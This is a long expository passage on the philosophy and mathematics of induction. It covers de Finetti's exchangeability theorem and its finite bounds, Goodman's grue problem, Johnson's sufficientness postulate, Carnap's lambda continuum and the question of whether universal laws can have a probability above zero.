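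A sequence of trials is now called exchangeable for a person if the probability they give to any string of outcomes depends only on how many successes and failures it contains. On this approach, as Zabell puts it, the answer to the old question of whether observing nature is like drawing balls from an urn depends on how far someone judges the observations exchangeable.

### One string in four orders

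Laplace's rule makes trials exchangeable. Write 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and take the string 1011. The rule gives a first success a probability of 1/2, then a failure 1/3, then a success 2/4, and then another success 3/5. The product is

1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20.

The string 1110 has different factors, 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, but the same product, 1/20. The denominators are always 2, 3, 4 and 5, and changing the order only rearranges the numerators, which are 1, 2 and 3 for the successes and 1 for the failure. The four possible orders together have a probability of 4/20, or 1/5, which is also the probability of three successes in four throws on Bayes's table.

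Exchangeable trials need not be independent. Under Laplace's rule, a success on the first trial raises the probability of a success on the second from 1/2 to 2/3. A person with exchangeable probabilities can therefore learn from past trials, but the order of the successes and failures must not affect their predictions.

### Any exchangeable sequence is a choice among urns

If a person judges n trials exchangeable, then for each k from 0 to n, every order of k successes and n − k failures is equally probable. The same is true of the colors when all the balls are drawn, one by one, from an urn with k black balls and n − k white ones.

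The person's probabilities therefore match those of a two-stage game, a result known as the finite representation theorem. There are n + 1 urns, each with n balls, holding 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n black balls. Someone picks the urn with k black balls with probability p_k, then draws out all its balls one by one in random order. Each p_k is the person's probability of k successes in total, and together these weights determine the probability of every string.

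The theorem explains why Laplace's infinite urn and the finite urn of Prevost and L'Huilier lead to the same rule. Both set-ups are exchangeable and give each possible number of successes in n draws the same probability, 1/(n+1). They therefore assign the same probability to every sequence of n draws, and to each next draw given the earlier ones.

With other weights the predictions change. In 1937 de Finetti published a general rule of succession that holds for any exchangeable trials, and it is easy to derive for an event that has never happened. After n failures, the string of n + 1 trials can end in two ways. It can end in another failure, and then there are no successes at all. Or it can end in a success, which is one of n + 1 equally probable places for a single success. Let q be the probability of no success in n + 1 trials divided by the probability of exactly one, both judged before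 any trial. The probability that the next trial succeeds is then

1 / (1 + (n + 1)q).

If q is 1, no success and exactly one success were equally probable, and the formula gives Laplace's 1/(n+2), which is 1/12 after ten failures. Someone who thought no success ten times as probable as exactly one gets 1/111 from the same ten failures. If someone knew that an urn of eleven balls held exactly one black ball, q is 0, and after ten white draws the next ball is certain to be black. Venn had objected that a run of one outcome sometimes makes the other more likely, and Zabell notes that de Finetti's rule allows for such cases.

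### From urns to coins

If the trials could go on without limit, and the person would judge them exchangeable however far they went, coins can take the place of the urns. The probability of any particular string with h successes in n trials is then

∫ p^h (1−p)^(n−h) dμ(p),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. In words, it is as if someone picked a coin with an unknown chance p of success, using the probabilities μ, and then tossed it again and again. The μ in the formula is the mixing prior, and when it is uniform the formula reduces to Laplace's case. *The Characteristic Function of a Random Phenomenon*, the paper in which de Finetti presented the formula to a congress in Bologna in 1928, is available in a translation by Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015). The modern statement, as in *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023), is that an unlimited sequence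 of successes and failures is exchangeable if and only if it is such a mixture of coins, and that only one mixing prior fits.

Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, sketches a proof that treats the first n trials as draws from an urn of N balls, where N is much larger than n. Removing a few balls hardly changes the proportion of black ones, so the draws are almost like tosses of a coin whose chance of success is the fraction of black balls in the urn. If half the balls are black, the probability of drawing two black balls is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22.2%, with ten balls and 24.97% with a thousand, compared with 25% for two successes with a fair coin. As N grows, the difference vanishes and the possible fractions fill the range from 0 to 1.

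De Finetti's theorem needs the assumption that the sequence can continue without end. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) credits the statistician Persi Diaconis with the standard counterexample for finite sequences, which amounts to drawing both balls from an urn that holds one black and one white. The two possible orders each have probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable. But no mixture of coins reproduces it, because any coin can land the same way twice and the two balls never match. The pair can't even be the start of three exchangeable draws, because any two of the three would then have to differ in colour, and three balls of two colours always include a matching pair.

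Diaconis and David Freedman worked out how much this matters in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). If k trials with two possible outcomes are the first of n exchangeable trials, some mixture of coins comes within a distance of 4k/n of the right probabilities. Distance here means twice the largest difference in the probability of any event, a convention that *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* (2021) spells out. For the first ten trials out of a thousand, that mixture's probability for any event is off by at most two percentage points.

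A second bound from the same paper, k(k−1)/n, holds for any number of outcomes and is better for very short strings. For the two balls it allows an error of one half, which is the actual error, because the urn always produces one ball of each colour, while a fair coin, the best available approximation, gives one of each outcome half the time.

The bound limits absolute differences, so the probability the coins give for a rare event could still be wrong by orders of magnitude. An error of two percentage points is large for the probability of an airline crash, though it would be small for the probability of drawing a particular color of marble.

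### Chance without chances

De Finetti held that objective chances do not exist, and the theorem was the core of his argument. Bayes and Laplace had to refer to an unknown chance that the sun rises, although nothing like the ball in Bayes's table example had set it. A person who judges mornings exchangeable only needs to assign probabilities to sequences of sunrises, which anyone can observe. By the theorem, that person will reason exactly as if they had a prior over an unknown chance, so the chance is only a device for calculation.

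De Finetti showed in the 1928 paper that if a long series of trials has an observed frequency f, the person will come to expect a frequency close to f in later trials, as long as the mixing prior gives some weight to chances near f. This holds for a very wide range of priors. He also remarked that people frequently used and even abused Laplace's rule, which is exact only when every frequency is equally probable beforehand.

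Zabell considers this a profound answer to Hume. Someone who judges past and future exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect the future to resemble the past, though the argument doesn't give a unique probability. The philosopher Brian Skyrms makes a similarly strong claim in *Grades of Inductive Skepticism* (2014): "If your degrees of belief are exchangeable, you cannot be an inductive skeptic."

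The slogan seems too strong if it means that such a person must learn from experience. Boole's urn, in which past draws give no information about the next one, is also exchangeable, with a mixing prior that puts all the weight on a fair coin. Skyrms discusses a milder case, a dogmatist who is sure that a coin favours heads. If the true chance of heads is 1/4, the dogmatist will never find it but will remain certain of eventually finding it. Skyrms makes the stronger claim for priors that give some weight to every interval of chances, and for those priors the result does guarantee learning.

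De Finetti's theorem guarantees less about events that have never happened than about others. After 1,000 trials without an occurrence, a beta prior with one virtual success gives the next trial a probability of about one in a thousand, and a prior with 0.001 virtual successes gives about one in a million. Both are close to the observed frequency of zero, so both are consistent with the theorem.

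Some also doubt that the theorem gets rid of chance. The statistician I. J. Good objected that nobody would accept Johnson's postulate without already having physical probability and independence in mind. Schwarz objects that a scientist who strictly follows de Finetti can't say that radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds, only that their own beliefs about decays have a certain structure. Another scientist whose beliefs have different symmetries might arrive at 42 years. Schwarz proposes declaring some priors irrational, which restores much of the objectivity but gives up de Finetti's view that the choice of prior is personal.

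### Why judge the trials exchangeable?

Johnson and de Finetti replaced a vague belief in the uniformity of nature with a precise condition, exchangeability, but they did not show that anyone must accept it. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, contrasts de Finetti's view with the early work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who treated exchangeability as a requirement of rationality for anyone with no evidence about order. De Finetti considered it a personal judgement that requires knowledge of the situation.

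The laws of probability don't require anyone to judge observations exchangeable. Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, imagines a person who starts out confident, for no reason, that they will see 100 black ravens and then a white one. After seeing 100 black ravens, this person expects a white one and has made no error in calculation. Their beliefs are not exchangeable, since they give this order far more probability than an order with the white raven in the middle. That describes how the person differs from ordinary reasoners, but Schwarz wants an account of why such a person is irrational, and regards de Finetti's answer as a capitulation to the sceptic.

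Random sampling sometimes justifies exchangeability. In *Random Emeralds*, Neth proves that a person's probabilities for a property must be exchangeable if the objects are equally likely to turn up in any order and learning which objects have the property gives no information about when they will turn up. A buyer who mixes a batch of parts before testing them can meet both conditions, but a forecaster counting years cannot meet the first.

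Schwarz offers a more modest explanation of why people's beliefs tend to have such symmetries. Fifty coin tosses have more than a quadrillion possible sequences, and no brain could store a separate probability for each. A person with exchangeable beliefs and a beta prior has to remember only the two virtual counts. This may well explain why people have such beliefs, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are true.

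Schwarz also gives an example in which exchangeability looks like a mistake. Suppose sixteen tosses alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. Most people would expect heads next. Exchangeability requires the same prediction as for any other order of eight heads and eight tails, and Laplace's rule then gives heads a probability of 1/2.

### Learning, wear and weather

De Finetti knew that order often matters. The 1928 paper excludes a marksman's shots, because practice improves the aim and fatigue worsens it. It also excludes rainy days, which come in spells, and the days on which a neighbour shaves, which come at regular intervals.

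Wear is another case, and it matters more for forecasting accidents. Suppose a machine has broken down in two of its ten years. If the breakdowns came in years one and two, the owner may think the early faults are gone. If they came in years nine and ten, the machine probably needs replacing. Laplace's rule gives a 3/12 probability of a breakdown in the coming year in both cases.

In *Learning and Projectibility*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes argues that exchangeability would serve animals badly, because survival depends on adapting to change, while a running average moves more and more slowly as observations pile up. Laplace's rule has the same defect. If an animal used the rule and met a new predator on ten trials in a row after 1,000 trials without one, it would put the probability of meeting the predator on the next trial at 11/1,012, or about 1%.

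An analyst can check whether the successes in a mixed record cluster or drift, but an unbroken run of failures allows no such check, because n failures have only one order. One would expect ten years without a collapse from a sound bridge with a constant, tiny risk, and also from a bridge whose risk is growing but still small. The case for exchangeability must then rest entirely on evidence from outside the record, such as an engineer's knowledge of corrosion.

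### Partial exchangeability

From 1938 de Finetti and others looked for weaker symmetries that would still support prediction. One that suits the weather requires equal probability only for sequences of dry (D) and wet (W) days that begin with the same kind of day and contain the same number of each kind of step (dry to dry, dry to wet, wet to wet and wet to dry), rather than for all orders of the same days. DDWWWD and DWWWDD must therefore have the same probability. DWDWDW has just as many wet days but different steps, so its probability may differ.

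Statisticians call this Markov exchangeability, after the Markov chain, a process in which the chances for each trial depend only on the previous outcome. Freedman proved in 1962 that it implies a mixture of Markov chains, much as full exchangeability implies a mixture of coins, at least for processes whose probabilities do not change over time.

In the simplest version, a forecaster applies Laplace's rule twice, with separate uniform priors for what follows a dry day and what follows a wet one. Suppose 3 of the 15 days that followed a dry day were wet, as were 12 of the 15 that followed a wet day. The probability of rain tomorrow is then 4/17, or 24%, if today is dry and 13/17, or 76%, if it is wet. The ordinary rule pools all 30 days and gives 50% in either case.

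This also answers Zabell's complaint that Laplace's formula ignores the order of sunrises and missed mornings. If the chance of a sunrise can differ after a sunrise and after a missed morning, a sun that has gone out can be very likely to stay out. But an unbroken record of sunrises contains no missed mornings, so the chance of a sunrise after one comes entirely from the prior.

Another weak symmetry applies to trials of different types, such as Huttegger's examples of tosses of two coins and a medical trial with men and women. A person may judge the outcomes exchangeable within each group but not across groups. That person can still use one group to inform predictions about the other, by choosing a prior in which the two chances tend to be similar. The same approach suits the old and new contrast agents, and the old agent's record counts for less as more patients receive the new one.

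Neither version copes with ageing, because in each the underlying chances stay the same over time.

### Goodman's grue

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a problem that arises even when the order of observations seems not to matter. He called an emerald "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far is therefore both green and grue. But if the next emerald is grue, it will be blue, so the same evidence seems to support conflicting predictions.

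Exchangeability seems to solve the grue problem. Suppose that someone will observe ten emeralds, and that "all are grue" means that the first five are green and the last five blue. Five green and five blue emeralds can appear in 252 orders, which are all equally probable under exchangeability. Neth points out that "all are grue" therefore has a prior probability of at most 1/252. With fifty emeralds, the first five of them green, the limit is 1 in 2,118,760. Exchangeability puts no such limit on the probability that all are green, because that hypothesis has only one possible order.

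But the argument also works in reverse. An emerald is "bleen" if it is blue and observed, or green and not yet observed. A person whose beliefs are exchangeable for grue and bleen must find it very improbable that all the emeralds are green.

In Schwarz's version with ravens, a raven is "blight" if it is one of the first 100 and black, or comes later and is white. After 100 black ravens, someone who applies Laplace's rule to black and white gives the next raven a probability of 1/102 of being white. Someone who applies it to blight and its opposite has seen 100 blight ravens, and gives the next one a probability of 101/102 of being blight, and so of being white. The rule therefore makes the first white raven either very improbable or nearly certain, depending on how the ravens are described.

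Skyrms accepts this. On this view, whether a property is fit to be projected into the future depends on the symmetries in a person's beliefs, and a person with exchangeable beliefs about grue does reason inductively, but about grue. That person and someone with exchangeable beliefs about green can each predict that the other will go wrong. The view offers no argument that would change the grue believer's mind, which is again Schwarz's complaint.

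Neth thinks that more is possible when the sampling is random. Suppose that someone will draw two emeralds in random order, and that both are blue with probability 60% and both green with probability 40%. Learning that a particular emerald is green doesn't change the probability that it comes first. Learning that it is grue makes it 60% likely to come second, because it is then either green and first or blue and second. So green meets the condition that a property should carry no information about when an object turns up, and grue fails it. A believer in grue could deny this, but would have to hold that an emerald's colour helps to predict its place in a random draw.

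The reply depends on random sampling, so it does not carry over to a run of years. *On projecting grue* (1976) argues that no predicate can be ruled out in advance, and that the right one to project depends on how the sample is random and is sometimes "grue". For example, a person who knows that a supplier packed 100 black marbles on top of a layer of white ones should expect white after the hundredth draw. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks that later years will differ because conditions changed at a certain date needs evidence of the change, and one who counts all the years alike needs evidence that nothing relevant changed.

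## Johnson's postulate and Carnap's continuum, 1932 to 1980

Many trials have more than two possible outcomes. A flight, for example, can end normally, in a near miss or in a crash. Laplace proposed a rule for such cases in 1778. If there are t possible outcomes, and outcome i has occurred n_i times in n trials, the probability that it occurs on the next trial is (n_i + 1)/(n + t). The rule follows from a prior that makes every combination of chances for the t outcomes equally likely.

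Johnson derived the same formula in 1924 without mentioning chances, by assuming that every possible set of counts is equally probable. For ten draws, counts of 7 red, 3 blue and 0 green would then be as probable as counts of 4, 3 and 3. Broad, reviewing the argument, wrote that he had rarely seen better mathematics or worse probability. Johnson also grew uneasy about the assumption and replaced it with a weaker one in a new argument, published in 1932 after his death.

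### What Johnson assumed

Johnson kept exchangeability and assumed that every sequence of outcomes is possible. He added the sufficientness postulate, under which the probability that the next outcome is of a given kind depends only on how often that kind has come up and on the number of trials. After ten draws without a green marble, for example, green must have the same probability whether the ten were all red or half red and half blue. The statistician I. J. Good chose the name "sufficientness" because "sufficiency" already had a technical meaning in statistics.

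If there are at least three kinds, these assumptions lead to a single formula for the probability that the next trial brings kind i:

(n_i + λg_i) / (n + λ).

Here g_i is the prior share of kind i, its probability before any trial, and these shares add up to 1. The number λ (lambda) is the same for every kind and does not change as trials accumulate. Johnson gave every kind the same share, 1/t, but the proof also works for unequal shares.

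The formula extends the beta rule to several kinds. λ is the total number of virtual trials, and λg_i is the number that produced kind i. The prior for the contrast agent, with 0.042 virtual reactions in about 28 virtual patients, has a λ of about 28 and a share of 0.15% for a serious reaction. With more than two kinds, statisticians call the corresponding prior a Dirichlet distribution.

If the trials must end, λ can also be negative. For cards dealt from a full pack, the formula holds with λ = −52 and a share of 1/4 for each suit, as long as no suit could have run out. After ten cards without a heart, the next is a heart with probability (0 − 13)/(10 − 52), or 31%, so a run of non-occurrences makes the event more likely. λ must be positive if the trials could go on for ever and earlier trials affect the probabilities of later ones.

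### Why the steps must be equal

Johnson only sketched the proof. Zabell filled the gaps in 1982, and *W.E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate* (1984) gives the whole argument, which uses little more than addition.

Two possible records of ten draws, with counts in the order red, blue, green, are 7-3-0 and 6-4-0. Green has the same count in both, so it has the same probability in both, and so must red and blue together. The probability red loses when its count falls from 7 to 6 therefore equals what blue gains when its count rises from 3 to 4. Green's count is also the same in 6-3-1 and 5-4-1, so what red loses between 6 and 5 equals that same gain for blue. Red's probability therefore falls by the same amount from 7 to 6 as from 6 to 5.

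Other comparisons extend this to every count and every colour. If b is the size of the step, and a_i is the probability of kind i when its count is zero, the probability of kind i after n trials is a_i + b × n_i. The probabilities of all the kinds must add up to 1, so the sum of the a_i plus bn equals 1. Unless b is zero, dividing through by b turns the probability into

(n_i + k_i) / (n + K),

where k_i is a_i/b and K is the sum of the k_i. This is Johnson's formula, with λ = K and g_i = k_i/K.

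So far the virtual counts k_i could still be different after eleven trials from what they were after ten. Exchangeability rules this out, because red followed by blue must be as probable as blue followed by red. Let k be a virtual count after n trials and k′ the same count after n + 1. The denominators cancel, leaving

(n_R + k_R)(n_B + k′_B) = (n_B + k_B)(n_R + k′_R).

If all n trials are green, n_R and n_B are zero and the equation becomes k_R k′_B = k_B k′_R. If all n are blue, it becomes k_R(n + k′_B) = (n + k_B)k′_R. Subtracting the first from the second gives k_R = k′_R.

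The argument fails when there are only two kinds. If every marble is red or blue, the number of draws and red's count determine blue's count, and there is no third colour to hold constant while the other two change. Any exchangeable probabilities then satisfy the postulate, including many that do not fit the formula. One example is the buyer who thinks a bag equally likely to be 10% or 50% green. After two draws, this buyer gives green a probability of 19% if neither marble was green, 39% if one was and 48% if both were. The first green marble adds 20 percentage points and the second only 9.

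An event that has never happened usually has just two outcomes, occurrence and non-occurrence, and anyone who wants the formula in that case has to assume equal steps outright. According to Zabell, Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker proved in 1979 that only beta priors have equal steps in an unlimited exchangeable sequence, so assuming equal steps amounts to choosing a beta prior. A forecaster could create a third outcome by dividing the non-occurrences, say into normal flights and near misses, but the postulate would then require that near misses have no bearing on the risk of a crash.

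### Carnap's two measures

Carnap worked out much of this again from the 1940s onwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he had read Johnson's 1924 discussion of exchangeability and taken notes on it, but had evidently forgotten it. He wanted an inductive logic in which evidence supports a hypothesis to a definite degree, just as premises entail a conclusion in deductive logic.

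Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* (1945) outlines the system he published in full in 1950. It starts from a language with names for individuals and a list of basic properties. A state-description records which properties each individual has. For four balls that are each black or not black, there are 16 state-descriptions. A structure-description records only how many individuals are of each kind, so the same four balls have five structure-descriptions.

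Boole had compared these two lists a century earlier. Equal probabilities for all state-descriptions give Boole's urn, in which past draws do not change the probability of the next one. Carnap thought that Wittgenstein had defined probability this way in the *Tractatus*, and rejected the definition because it rules out learning from experience.

Carnap's preferred measure gives equal probability to the structure-descriptions. The probability that all four balls are black is then 1/5. The six ways of having two black balls share another 1/5, so each has a probability of only 1/30. Each uniform arrangement is more probable at the start than any mixed one, which makes it possible to learn from a run of black balls. Carnap wrote that this measure could be justified only by its consequences.

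For a single property the result is Laplace's rule, but Carnap objected to applying that rule to any property whatever. After 7 red, 3 blue and 0 green marbles, the two-outcome rule gives 8/12 for red, 4/12 for blue and 1/12 for green, which add up to more than 1. The remedy was to count how many of the finest descriptions in the language a property covers, which Carnap called its width. If k is the number of finest descriptions and w the width of the property, then after r occurrences in n trials the probability is

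(r + w) / (n + k).

This also removes the contradiction Keynes exposed in assigning "one half for everything". In a language whose basic properties are "rainy" and "cold", a day has four most specific descriptions. "Rainy" covers two of them and has an initial probability of 1/2, while "rainy and cold" covers one and has an initial probability of 1/4.

However, the probabilities now depend on the vocabulary, because each additional basic property doubles k. Suppose that none of ten observed individuals has a certain basic property. If it is the only one in the language, the probability that the next individual has it is 1/12, or 8.3%. If the language has three basic properties, the probability is 4/18, or 22%. With ten it is 512/1,034, or 49.5%, so the ten observations have had almost no effect. This happens even if the added properties are unrelated to the one in question, which is a serious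 fault in a rule for determining what the evidence supports.

### From one method to a continuum

In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap replaced the single measure with a family of them, one for each value of λ. With equal shares for all kinds, the formula was (n_i + λ/t)/(n + λ). Carnap at first assumed both this formula and the sufficientness postulate. His collaborator John Kemeny soon showed that with more than two kinds, the postulate is enough to derive the formula. For two kinds, Carnap and Wolfgang Stegmüller added the assumption of equal steps in 1959. The last version, published in 1980, ten years after Carnap's death, also allowed unequal shares.

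λ controls a compromise between the data and the prior, as one can see by rewriting the general formula as a weighted average:

n/(n + λ) × (observed frequency) + λ/(n + λ) × (prior share).

Suppose that ten draws have produced 7 red marbles, 3 blue and no green, and that the three colours have equal shares.

| λ | Red next | Blue next | Green next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 30.3% | 3.0% |
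| 3 | 61.5% | 30.8% | 7.7% |
| 30 | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| Infinite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

With λ = 0, the formula gives the observed frequency, so green has a probability of zero after a single draw of another colour. This violates the assumption that every sequence is possible, so λ = 0 is a limit of the family and not a member. When λ equals t, the number of kinds (here 3), the formula becomes Laplace's rule for t kinds. When λ is infinite, the draws don't change the probabilities, as with equally probable state-descriptions.

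The choice of λ matters most for the colour that has never appeared. If the draws continue to 1,000 in the same proportions, red's probability is 70.0% with λ = 1 and 68.9% with λ = 30, while green's is 0.03% and 0.97%, a factor of 29. More draws will not reduce this ratio, because the numerator for a colour with a count of zero is still its virtual count, λg_i. For every positive λ, a universal generalisation about an endless sequence also has zero probability, a defect that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka later repaired.

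### Two shades of green

Setting λ equal to the number of kinds makes the answer depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. If a second observer of the same ten draws distinguishes lime from emerald, there are four kinds, so λ is 4 and each shade of green has a probability of 1/14. Together the two shades have 14.3%, nearly twice the 7.7% that the first observer gave to green. An observer who distinguishes ten shades of green has twelve kinds and gives green 10/22, or 45%. That observer gives red only 36%, even though seven of the ten draws were red and none were green.

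After 100 flights without a crash, Laplace's rule gives the next flight a 1.0% chance of crashing if the outcomes are "crash" and "no crash". If the analyst instead counts four causes of crashes as separate outcomes, the total chance of a crash is 4/105, or 3.8%.

Holding λ at 3 doesn't solve the problem as long as the shares are equal. With four kinds, the two greens together would have half the prior probability instead of a third, and the answer would be 11.5%. It stays at 7.7% only if lime and emerald divide green's original share, with 1/6 each. Carnap's later system permits unequal shares, and its formula gives the same total for green however finely one divides it, provided the parts' shares add up to green's.

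The difficulty is then how to set the shares. Giving green a third of the prior probability needs a reason, and counting the entries on a list no longer provides one. In the last version, Carnap proposed basing each kind's share on how much of a space of qualities, such as the space of colours, it takes up. That might work for colours, but it is hard to imagine a comparable space for the possible outcomes of a flight.

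All these versions need a complete list of kinds before the first trial. Statisticians have since extended Johnson's approach to lists that can grow as new kinds appear. *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) reviews this work.

### Who should choose lambda?

In 1952 Carnap compared an inductive method to a car or a saw. People can replace one that no longer satisfies them, provided they find a better one. He also worked out which λ performs best in a given world, taking the best to be the one with the smallest average squared error. If S is the sum of the squares of the kinds' true proportions, the best value is

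λ = (1 − S) / (S − 1/t).

S measures how uniform the world is. If every marble is red, S is 1 and the best λ is 0, which means using the observed frequency as the estimate. If the three colours are equally common, S is 1/3 and the best λ is infinite, because the initial assumption of equal shares is correct. Between these extremes, the best λ falls as S rises. For a bag with 70% red marbles, 30% blue and no green, S is 0.58 and the best λ is 1.7.

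Nobody knows S in advance. One can estimate it from the draws so far, but that assumes later draws will resemble them, and a method of induction was supposed to determine how far to expect this. Carnap had already conceded in 1950 that each of any two methods does better than the other in some possible worlds. The criterion also averages the error over all the colours, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. In the bag without green marbles, the best λ still gives green a probability of 4.8% after the ten draws.

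Carnap later moved away from choosing a method by its past success and preferred to choose on principle. By then he had accepted so many methods that his position was closer to that of the subjectivists. His student Richard Jeffrey went further and accepted any probabilities that obey the laws of probability.

For a subjectivist such as de Finetti, λ expresses how much someone thinks they already know about the bag, and it needs no justification from the structure of language or of the world. A buyer who has handled thousands of similar bags can reasonably use a λ in the hundreds, while one who has never seen such a bag should use a small one. As Huttegger describes this view, people are rational if their rule for learning is consistent with their assumptions. Someone who uses Johnson's formula but rejects the sufficientness postulate is making a mistake, but two people can use different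 values of λ without either being mistaken.

That seems right as an account of what λ means, but it doesn't help someone who has no opinion about λ. Good suggested assigning probabilities to several values of λ and updating those probabilities on the data. Suppose an observer gives λ = 1 and λ = 30 equal probability. After ten draws without green, the probability of green is 3.1% if all ten marbles were red, 7.1% if seven were red and three blue, and 9.4% if five were red and five blue. A varied record is evidence for a large λ, which makes colours that have not yet appeared more probable. This is sensible, but it violates the sufficientness postulate, under which the probability of green should not depend on how the other draws divide between red and blue.

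### Reading lambda from bets

If λ expresses a person's judgement, it should show up in that person's choices. *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method and to Suggest Corrections of Probability Judgments* (Wakker 2002) derives the formula from choices alone. A doctor has seen a series of patients, each with exactly one disease from a list, and considers treatments that help only if the next patient has a particular disease. For each treatment, the doctor finds some guaranteed sum of money equally attractive.

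De Finetti would have read the doctor's probabilities directly from these sums. But a cautious person might accept $300,000 in place of a 50% chance of a million dollars, and de Finetti's method would put that chance at 30%. Wakker avoids this error by first using other choices to measure how much the doctor values different amounts of money.

Four conditions on the doctor's choices lead to Carnap's formula. The value the doctor places on money must not change as patients come in. Seeing a patient with a disease must make a bet on that disease more attractive. The order of the patients must not matter. The last condition, which Wakker calls disjoint causality, is the sufficientness postulate expressed in bets: after a patient with a different disease from the one bet on, the value of the bet must not depend on which different disease it was. If there are at least three diseases and the doctor's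 choices also meet some standard consistency requirements, these conditions hold exactly when the doctor follows Carnap's formula with a positive λ.

The choices also determine λ. Suppose someone values a $1 bet on green at 33.3 cents before any draw, with stakes small enough that caution hardly matters. If the value falls to 25 cents after one red marble, then λ/3 divided by 1 + λ is 0.25, and λ is 3. If it falls only to 32.3 cents, λ is about 30. People who say they have no idea what λ should be may therefore find that their bets imply a value, though this doesn't show that the bets are wise.

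Wakker says that disjoint causality will often fail. If two diseases have a common cause, a case of one is evidence that the other is also present. The condition would be plausible if each disease came from its own family of bacteria, the families acted independently, and each patient caught the disease whose bacteria reached them first.

### Near misses and other similar kinds

The sufficientness postulate ignores similarities between outcomes, though most lists of outcomes contain some that are similar. After 1,000 flights without a crash, it requires the same probability of a crash on the next flight whether 2 or 200 of those flights were near misses, which a safety engineer would not accept. The objection is especially serious for events that have never happened, because evidence about similar events is often the best available.

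Carnap's 1945 system did allow a little reasoning by analogy. Suppose swans are either large or small, and either white or not white, which makes four kinds. Before any observation, a large swan has a probability of 1/2 of being white, and after one large white swan this rises to 2/3. But a small swan's probability of being white stays at 1/2 however many large white swans are observed, because "small and white" and "small and not white" both still have a count of zero and so are equally probable. After 100 large white swans, each has a probability of 1/104.

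Patrick Maher's *Explication of Inductive Probability* (2010) defends Carnap and calls most of the common criticisms spurious. Maher developed one of the repairs from an idea of Carnap's, dividing belief between two hypotheses. Under the first, size and colour may be connected, and Carnap's formula applies to the four kinds. Under the second, they are independent, and the formula applies to size and colour separately. With equal belief in each hypothesis and one virtual trial for each outcome, observing 100 large white swans raises the probability that a small swan is white to 94%. Huttegger doubts that independence is what makes kinds similar, and the method does not help with kinds such as near misses and crashes, which do not divide neatly into two sets of properties.

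Skyrms proposed a more general repair that keeps exchangeability and drops the sufficientness postulate. He mixes several versions of Carnap's formula with different prior shares. His example is a wheel of fortune, where a result in one place should make neighbouring places more likely too.

For example, suppose a wholesaler sells bags that are either mostly green or mostly red. A buyer thinks the two types equally likely and uses λ = 10 for both. For the green type, the shares are 45% lime, 45% emerald and 10% red. For the red type, they are 5%, 5% and 90%. Before any draw, the probability of emerald is 25%. Drawing one lime marble raises it to 37%, because lime suggests a green bag, while drawing one red marble instead lowers it to 8%. An airline analyst could similarly mix a prior for safe airlines with one for careless airlines, so that near misses raise the probability of a crash.

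The influence fades as the record grows. After 1,000 lime marbles in a row, the buyer is practically certain that the bag is the green type, but the probability of emerald has fallen to about 0.4%. Huttegger explains that exchangeability makes this unavoidable, since the count of one kind can affect the probability of another only through the prior. The fading is often reasonable, because a thousand marbles without an emerald are good evidence that emeralds are rare in that bag, however many limes it holds.

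Other philosophers, including Domenico Costantini and Ilkka Niiniluoto, wanted the influence of similar kinds to last, and gave up exchangeability as well. In their formulas the counts of similar kinds enter the predictive probability directly, so the probability of a kind need not approach its observed frequency, even in an endless record. Critics consider this a fatal flaw. Huttegger replies that it is appropriate when one outcome makes another more likely on later trials, because overall frequencies do not reveal such a connection. He objects instead that these formulas seem ad hoc, since nobody has shown which assumptions about the trials would lead to them. Johnson's theorem identifies those assumptions for the original formula, so anyone considering it can check whether they believe them, and for near misses and crashes they should not.

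## Giving universal laws a probability above zero, from 1919

A universal generalisation is a claim that every instance, past and future, has some property, such as "all ravens are black" or "this airline will never have a fatal crash". If there are infinitely many instances, Carnap's formula gives every such claim a probability of zero for any positive λ.

### How the probability falls to zero

Under Laplace's rule, after n instances without an exception, the probability that the next m all conform is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which approaches zero as m grows.

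Other values of λ change only how fast the probability of seeing no exception falls to zero. Let a be the number of virtual exceptions in the prior, which is λ times the prior share of exceptions. After n + j conforming instances, the next is an exception with probability a/(n + j + λ). These probabilities shrink as j grows, but so slowly that their sum has no limit, so an exception is certain to come eventually.

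The prior for the new contrast agent had only 0.042 virtual reactions. After the 167 patients without a serious reaction, that prior gives a probability of about 70% that the next million patients will have none either. The probability drops to one half only after nearly three billion patients, so in this case it has no practical importance that the prior gives zero probability to a serious reaction never occurring.

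The uniform prior also gives "All ravens are black" a probability of zero, because the hypothesis corresponds to a chance of exactly 1, and the area under the curve above a single point is zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out, someone who starts with this prior and sees a million black ravens is still certain that not all ravens are black.

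Evidence can support a weaker claim, such as that more than 99.9% of ravens are black, which the treatise calls a soft hypothesis. After 3,000 observed ravens, all black, this claim has a probability of 95%. But a 99.9% chance of being black still implies exceptions in the long run, and according to the treatise, people who allow only soft hypotheses can no longer mean anything by "all ravens are black".

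Maher proposed to avoid the zero probability by assuming a finite number of ravens. The finite-urn formula then applies, but according to the treatise, it gives the generalisation that all ravens are black a probability of only 0.1% after 1,000 black ravens have been observed from a population of a million.

### Popper's conclusion and Carnap's reply

The philosopher Karl Popper welcomed the result that universal laws have probability zero. He held that a good theory has high content, meaning that it rules out a lot and so could fail in many ways. The more a theory rules out, the less probable it is, and a universal law rules out exceptions at every place and time. Martin and colleagues quote Popper's conclusion about science, "we do not aim at high probability". On this view, scientists propose bold theories, test them severely and provisionally keep those that pass, without considering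 how probable they are.

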